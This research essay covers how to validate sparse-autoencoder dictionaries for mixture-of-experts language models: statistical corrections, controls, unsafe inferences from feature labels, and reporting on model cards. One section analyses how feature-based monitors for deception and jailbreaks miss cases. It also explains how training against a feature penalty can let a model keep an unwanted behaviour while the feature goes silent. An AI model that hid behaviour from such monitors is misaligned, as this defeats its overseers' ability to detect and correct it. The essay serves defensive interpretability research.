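When many features are compared, chance alone can produce a sizable apparent effect. With 100 texts in each collection, the standard error of Cohen's $d$ is about 0.14. The largest of 131,072 random differences would typically be a little over four standard errors, or a $d$ of about 0.6. Reporting the top feature's $d$ from the same texts used to select it therefore exaggerates its effect.

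Held-out selection avoids this by dividing the texts before the search:

1. The researcher selects candidates on the first part and fixes every choice that affects the result, such as the pooling rule and the threshold.
2. The researcher tests only those candidates on the second part, once.
3. The report gives the effect measured on the second part, along with the number of features in the original search.

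If the false-positive rate is 0.001 in each part, about 0.13 irrelevant features would pass both tests in one layer, and about six would across 48 layers. Passages from the same document should stay in the same part, because otherwise the second part isn't really new data.

About six false positives may still be too many, so the second test also needs a correction for the number of candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of tests. For a 5% chance and 6,300 candidates, each candidate's p-value must be at most $0.05/6{,}300$, or about 0.000008. Testing all 6.3 million features, without first selecting candidates on separate data, would require a threshold of about 0.000000008.

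The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives in the list. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts everything up to the last rank $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share the researcher will tolerate. With $m = 131{,}072$ and $q = 0.05$, a list of 200 features requires a p-value of at most 0.000076 at rank 200. About ten irrelevant features would reach that level by chance, which is 5% of the list. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, and features in one dictionary can be related in more complicated ways. Repeating the whole search with randomly shuffled text labels shows how many features pass by chance on the actual data.

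None of these corrections removes a cue such as "wait", whose feature will pass on the second part as reliably as on the first.

### What an MoE version would need

The same experiments would be possible on MoE models, but most of them seem not to have been published.

| Test | Published for an MoE model? |
|---|---|
| Several seeds, comparing scores | yes, three runs of NR-SAE and its controls |
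| Several seeds, matching features | apparently not |
| Shuffled link between expert and dictionary bank | yes, at one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
| Dictionary trained on a model with random weights | apparently not |
| Explanations of a random router's choices | apparently not |
| Feature stability against tokens per expert | apparently not |

The three runs of NR-SAE show that its explained variance is repeatable, but they don't show that its features are. Matching features across runs would be easier than with an ordinary dictionary, because each bank serves the same expert in every run, so the search could stay within one bank. Comparing Arditi's two variants for gpt-oss-20b can't replace a comparison across seeds, because the variants also differ in L0.

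Randomising all the weights of an MoE model would show how much of a dictionary's score comes from the input text. Claims about experts also need a control with a random router. A router with random weights still sends similar vectors to similar experts, so most occurrences of the word "trainers" might go to the same few experts. A language model could then describe an expert as handling a list of words and predict better than chance when the router will select it, even though no training had specialised that expert.

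For this control, a researcher could take the residual-stream vectors from the trained model, multiply them by a random matrix with the same mean and variance as the router's, and record which experts would score highest. This avoids running a broken model. Explaining these selections with the same pipeline would give a baseline for RouterInterp's F1 of 0.492 on gpt-oss-20b. A second version could pick experts at random for each token, which would remove even the grouping by word. The shuffled control for NR-SAE tests something different, because it leaves the model's routing intact.

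The amount of data per expert matters most for dictionaries trained on single experts. When eight of 128 experts run on each token, it takes 800 million tokens of text to give the average expert 50 million. An expert that the router selects a tenth as often would need 8 billion tokens of text. Yet with 50 million tokens in the Gemma-2-2B experiment, only 29% of BatchTopK features matched the larger run.

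Smaller dictionaries may need fewer tokens, so activations per feature are a fairer comparison than total tokens. In the 5-million-token BatchTopK run, where 2.2% of features matched, an average feature was active at least 24,000 times ($5{,}000{,}000 \times 80 / 16{,}384$, using the lower of Ghosh and colleagues' two L0 settings). In NR-SAE, the figure is at most about 4,900 for an average expert ($625{,}000 \times 4 / 512$) and would be lower for a rarely selected one. A rarely selected expert's features may therefore vary between runs simply because they had too little data, which readers could not tell from the total number of training tokens alone.

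## What published dictionaries report, and the claims they cannot support

MoE dictionaries lack other results besides comparisons across seeds. The table covers five sets of dictionaries and draws on their builders' papers, model cards and web pages, and on measurements by outside researchers. "Not found" means only that no published result turned up, so the builders may still have run the test.

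| Test | DeepSeek R1 (Goodfire) | gpt-oss-20b (Arditi) | MoE models in *Qwen-Scope* | OLMoE-1B-7B (Lasy and colleagues) | Gemma 4 26B-A4B (Bistras and Johnson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | not found | FVU 0.037 to 0.232, measured by outsiders | not found | FVU 0.007 to 0.218 | explained variance 0.518 |
| Loss recovered | not found | not found | not found | not found | untested, according to the authors |
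| Expert-selection agreement | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Explanation scores | not found | for experts, not features | not found | for experts, not features | untested, according to the authors |
| Interventions | steering examples without success rates | not found | steering during the training of one model | not found | untested, according to the authors |
| Baselines | not found | yes, for predicting expert selection | the same training without steering | yes, for predicting expert selection | three matched controls |
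| Repeat seeds | not found | not found | not found | not found | three runs, comparing scores only |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b come from Lasy and colleagues, who trained the OLMoE dictionaries themselves but downloaded Arditi's. They used derivatives to estimate the effect of removing a feature but didn't remove it, so the table doesn't list this as an intervention. They acknowledge that the estimate doesn't account for reconstruction error or for the possibility that removing the feature would change which expert sets the threshold for selection.

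Their baselines show that the benefit of a dictionary can vary a lot. Dictionary features predicted expert selection much better than any baseline at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, but only somewhat better at layer 11 of OLMoE. In OLMoE, the features had an F1 of 0.740, compared with 0.680 for principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and 0.633 for counting pairs of adjacent tokens.

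### An example of restraint

Bistras and Johnson state the limits of their evidence unusually clearly. They say in the abstract that they haven't tested human meaning, downstream loss or causal faithfulness. In a longer list, they add that they haven't measured how well the reconstructed expert outputs add up to the layer's output, or whether different banks learned the same feature. They also never finished profiling the computation, so they call the possible causes of their method's slow training "suspects rather than findings".

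They are less careful in their last paragraphs, where they conclude that a sparse account of an MoE model should begin by dividing the computation as the router does. Their results support this advice for reconstruction at one layer, but they didn't test explanation.

### Five unsafe inferences

#### A labelled feature is active, so the model represents that concept

The description of feature 1738 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b begins "Brand and term suffixes". Lasy and colleagues print two examples for it, one mentioning a Leica microscope and the other a Leitz microscope. The feature may respond to the ends of brand names in general, to microscope makers, or to the parts of scientific papers that list equipment. If it responds to equipment lists, it could be active where there is no brand name.

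The language model that wrote the description saw more than two examples, so the description may be right. A researcher could check by testing it on brand names unrelated to microscopes and on equipment lists without brand names, then repeating the test with another feature's description. Some labels on Neuronpedia have no score. For example, feature 58,521 of another gpt-oss-20b dictionary has the automatic label "punctuation" and the note "No Scores".

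Dictionaries for untrained models can also have accurate labels, so a claim that the model has learned the concept needs a control with random weights as well.

#### No such feature is active, so the concept is absent

The toxicity features that the Qwen team found in English text worked much less well in Amharic, so their inactivity on an Amharic message is only weak evidence that the message is harmless. The team tested dense models, but language coverage could be just as uneven in an MoE dictionary.

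The selection rule can also hide a concept. If a TopK dictionary has an L0 of 100 and the hundredth-highest score at a token is 2.0, a toxicity feature that scores 1.9 counts as zero. In its experiment with synthetic safety data, the Qwen team treated features that were never active on the existing examples as not covered by them. But such a feature could have narrowly missed selection on many of those examples.

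A better test is to add passages known to contain the concept and count how many the feature misses. If it misses none of $n$ independent passages, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$, which is 10% for 30 passages and 1% for 300. This limit applies only to passages of the same kind, so testing 300 English passages doesn't set a limit for Amharic.

A linear probe on the original activation can help show where the information was lost. If the probe detects the concept in cases where the feature doesn't, the activation contains information that the feature missed, much as the dictionary at layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b lost information about routing.

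#### A feature follows an expert, so the expert specialises in it

Feature 41,223, which responds to "bruise" and other words for injuries, is one of the features that Lasy and colleagues associate with expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Suppose that it is active on one token in 10,000 and that the router sends 90% of those tokens to expert 2. The expert receives an eighth of all tokens, so the share of its tokens on which the feature is active is

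$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.125} = 0.00072$$

That is about one token in 1,400. The feature would be an excellent predictor of the expert, but only a tiny fraction of the tokens the expert processes would be about injuries.

Lasy and colleagues also argue that three recent findings show that certain experts take part in a task, but not that those experts do nothing else. The findings are that researchers could remove half of a model's experts and keep most of its ability to write code, that some experts in multilingual models favour particular languages, and that switching off a few experts can turn refusals on or off.

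A feature and an expert may also both respond to the same word. At layer 4 of gpt-oss-20b, counting pairs of adjacent tokens predicted expert selection almost as well as the dictionary did (0.535 against 0.569). At layer 12 the dictionary did much better, but only with many active features. Keeping one active feature per token cut its F1 from 0.730 to 0.185, below the 0.296 from counting single tokens.

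A claim that an expert specialises in a feature needs evidence of how often tokens with the feature go to the expert and how often tokens that go to the expert have the feature. It also needs an experiment that removes the expert and measures how much worse the model performs on tokens with and without the feature. Removing another expert that runs equally often would serve as a control.

#### The dictionary fits the base model, so it fits the post-trained version

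On the model card for the wide Qwen3-30B-A3B dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team writes that applying them to post-trained versions of the model is reasonable in most situations. The card's example command does this, but the card gives no measurements to support the advice.

The best evidence that base-model features carry over to a fine-tuned model comes from the team's experiment on repetition. The team had fine-tuned the MoE model on example answers before reinforcement learning, yet steering along repetition features still appears to have produced useful bad examples. If those features came from the released base-model dictionaries, at least their directions still had an effect after fine-tuning. This doesn't show that other features or their labels carried over.

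Other evidence suggests that post-training can change a model a lot. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a sparse approximation of how training for reasoning changed the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The approximation typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gained from that training, so much of the gain came from changes in these layers. But the changed layers could still write along directions the base model already used, which a dictionary trained on the base model would capture.

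*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) provides more direct evidence against transfer because it reports features that appear only in models with reasoning abilities. But the researchers picked those features by their association with reasoning vocabulary, so some may respond to cue words. Neither study used an MoE model.

A modest change in a property's direction can deactivate its feature. Suppose the feature's encoder points along the property's original direction, the property gives the feature a score of 1.1, and the feature needs a score of 1.0 to be active. If post-training rotates the property's direction by 30 degrees, the score falls to $1.1 \times \cos 30° = 0.95$, and the feature becomes inactive even though the model represents the property as strongly as before.

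A researcher can expose this by running the base and post-trained models on the same conversations and comparing reconstruction, loss after replacement and label error rates. For an MoE model, the researcher also has to remeasure any claimed link between a feature and an expert, because post-training may have changed the router.

#### The dictionary is wider, so it is more complete

The number of features in a dictionary doesn't by itself show how much the dictionary leaves out. The wide *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries have four times as many features as the narrow ones, but they aren't necessarily a fuller inventory of what the model has learned. Arditi's dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b all have the same width, yet at the same L0 the FVU is about five times as high at layer 16 as at layer 4. In the Gemma 4 experiment, a control reconstructed expert outputs less well than NR-SAE, even with sixteen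 times as many candidates per token.

Width also changes measures of coverage. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature for phishing, while a wider one has separate features for fake messages from banks, parcel services, tax offices and romantic partners. A training set with only fake bank messages covers all the phishing features in the narrow dictionary but only a quarter of those in the wider one. The wider dictionary shows this gap in the training set, but it may have no feature for some other kind of fraud.

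To compare the two widths fairly, researchers would train dictionaries of both widths at the same L0, each on enough text to converge. They would then count how many concepts from a list fixed in advance each dictionary detects at an acceptable error rate. Probes trained on the reconstruction error could show which of the undetected concepts the dictionary had left out.

### How the errors spread

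#### Monitors

*Qwen-Scope* suggests future work using features to look for deception, hidden objectives and susceptibility to jailbreaks. A monitor built from a base dictionary and automatic labels would rely on several of these inferences at once, and their errors would compound. Suppose a feature detects 80% of dangerous English conversations in the base model, 80% of those detections remain after post-training, and 80% of the remaining detections carry over to other languages. The monitor would then catch only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of dangerous conversations in those languages.

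The monitor's operators might never notice. If they review only the conversations that raise an alarm, they can measure how many alarms are false but not how many dangerous conversations the monitor misses. To estimate the misses, they would also need to review a random sample of the other conversations, which takes a lot of work when dangerous ones are rare.

#### Data filters

A filter's mistakes affect the next model trained on the filtered text. Suppose 2% of the text in each of two languages is toxic, and the filter catches 90% of it in the first language and 40% in the second. Ignoring false alarms, about 0.2% of the remaining text is toxic in the first language and about 1.2% in the second. If researchers check the filtered text with the same features, they will find no toxicity in either language, because the filter has already removed everything that activates those features.

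The same circularity can arise when researchers use features to choose which data to keep. For its synthetic safety data, the Qwen team had a language model rate how relevant each feature's description was to safety, which doesn't test whether the description is right. The team then partly tested the descriptions by checking whether prompts written from them activated the features, but it discarded the prompts that failed. The share that failed would have been a useful score for the descriptions.

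The team also warns that covering more features doesn't guarantee better behaviour, and it measured the behaviour of the fine-tuned model separately.

#### Training signals

Using a feature as a training signal carries a further risk, because training can change the relationship that made the feature useful. A typical penalty has the form

$$\lambda\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h - \alpha)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the direction that the feature's encoder reads, and $\alpha$ is the level above which the penalty applies. The penalty pushes the activation only along $w$. In a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, the model can use the 2,047 dimensions perpendicular to $w$ at no cost.

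Suppose that an unwanted behaviour occurs whenever two coordinates add up to more than 1, and that a feature reads only the first. The activation is $(1.0, 0.5)$, and the training loss penalises the feature but otherwise rewards the behaviour. Training can remove the penalty by eliminating the behaviour or by moving the activation to $(0, 1.5)$. In the second case, the sum is still 1.5 and the behaviour continues, but the feature is inactive and no longer detects it. Training could also move the relevant computation to a layer after the one the dictionary reads.

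The Qwen team's work on language mixing shows how to check for this. Before training with the penalty, the Chinese-language feature's score rose in the tokens leading up to an unwanted switch into Chinese in all five dense models. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an irrelevant language's direction had almost no effect. After training with the penalty, the team counted switches in the text itself, so the model could not have improved the result by switching without raising the feature's score.

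Some of Qwen3-8B's answers still contained unwanted Chinese after this training. Measuring the feature just before the model switches to Chinese in those answers would show whether it still predicts the switch. If its score no longer rises, the penalty has reduced the switching but also stopped the feature from predicting it.

The repetition experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because its reward depended on the text, so the model would not have increased its reward by representing repetition along other directions. The team decided not to penalise the repetition features directly because they also respond to harmless repetition.

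### The case for early release

One could object that requiring all these tests before release would leave most of them undone. A small team may be able to train a dictionary but not evaluate every layer, and outsiders can't test it unless they can download it. After Arditi released the gpt-oss-20b dictionaries, for example, Lasy and colleagues measured their reconstruction and discovered the weakness at layer 16. Delisle and Tan likewise found that extreme activations distort the scores of some dense *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries.

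Releases can also make validation easier. Goodfire supplies databases of the examples that activate each feature most strongly, because few independent researchers can run DeepSeek R1. These examples can reveal some bad labels, but they can't be used to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, or to determine what it does when only weakly active. Bistras and Johnson list their code, configurations and results as available but don't mention the trained dictionaries, so others may have to repeat the training before they can test individual features.

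The argument for early release is strong as long as users know that what they are getting is untested. Goodfire calls its R1 work "early", but such warnings can easily get lost. Neuronpedia lets anyone export its labels, and someone who copies the label "punctuation" into a spreadsheet may omit the "No Scores" notice. The warning therefore has to be part of each feature's record, such as a field reading "automatic label, unscored".

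A useful model card can be very short. The card for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, a dictionary for a dense model, lists the layer, width, L0, training text and token count in a few lines. It also reports an explained variance of about 0.804 and explanation scores of 0.724 for detection and 0.786 for fuzzing. Neuronpedia's page for one of Arditi's dictionaries, *gpt-oss-20b · 15-resid-post-aa*, shows "No Configuration Found" where such details would appear.

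To make early release reasonably safe, a card for an MoE dictionary should also state:

- the exact model checkpoint, including whether it is a base or post-trained model, and where in the layer the dictionary reads
- a version number and a record of replaced files
- the result of each test in the first table, or "not tested"
- known failures, such as poor layers or languages
- uses that the builders have not validated, especially monitoring, filtering and training.

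Writing "not tested" is much more useful than saying nothing, because it shows outsiders which tests to run first. It also keeps users from assuming that the builders ran a test and found nothing wrong.

### The least evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The features reconstruct the activation | explained variance on new text, with the width and L0, and with and without extreme activations |
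| The reconstruction can replace the activation in an MoE model | original, ablated and spliced losses, KL divergence and expert-selection agreement |
| A feature means what its label says | precision and recall on new passages, including near misses, and the same test with another feature's label |
| The model has learned the concept | the evidence for the label, plus a control with random weights |
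| A concept is absent | a low miss rate on known examples of the same kind and in the same language, and a validated probe that also finds nothing |
| The model uses a feature | a larger or more specific effect than random directions of equal size, with later expert selections both free and fixed |
| An expert specialises in a feature | how often each occurs with the other, a word-count baseline, and the effect of removing the expert |
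| A base dictionary works on a post-trained model | reconstruction, replacement and label error rates measured again on that model |
| A wider dictionary is more complete | better detection of a fixed list of concepts at equal L0, with enough training for both widths |
| A feature is repeatable | matches across several training seeds |
| A feature is better than a simpler method | a comparison with a probe, a difference of means or a prompt that uses the same data |
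| A feature is fit for a monitor or filter | error rates on whole passages at realistic frequencies, including a random sample of passages it didn't flag |
| A feature is fit for a training signal | a separate measure of the behaviour before and after training, and a check that the feature still tracks it |
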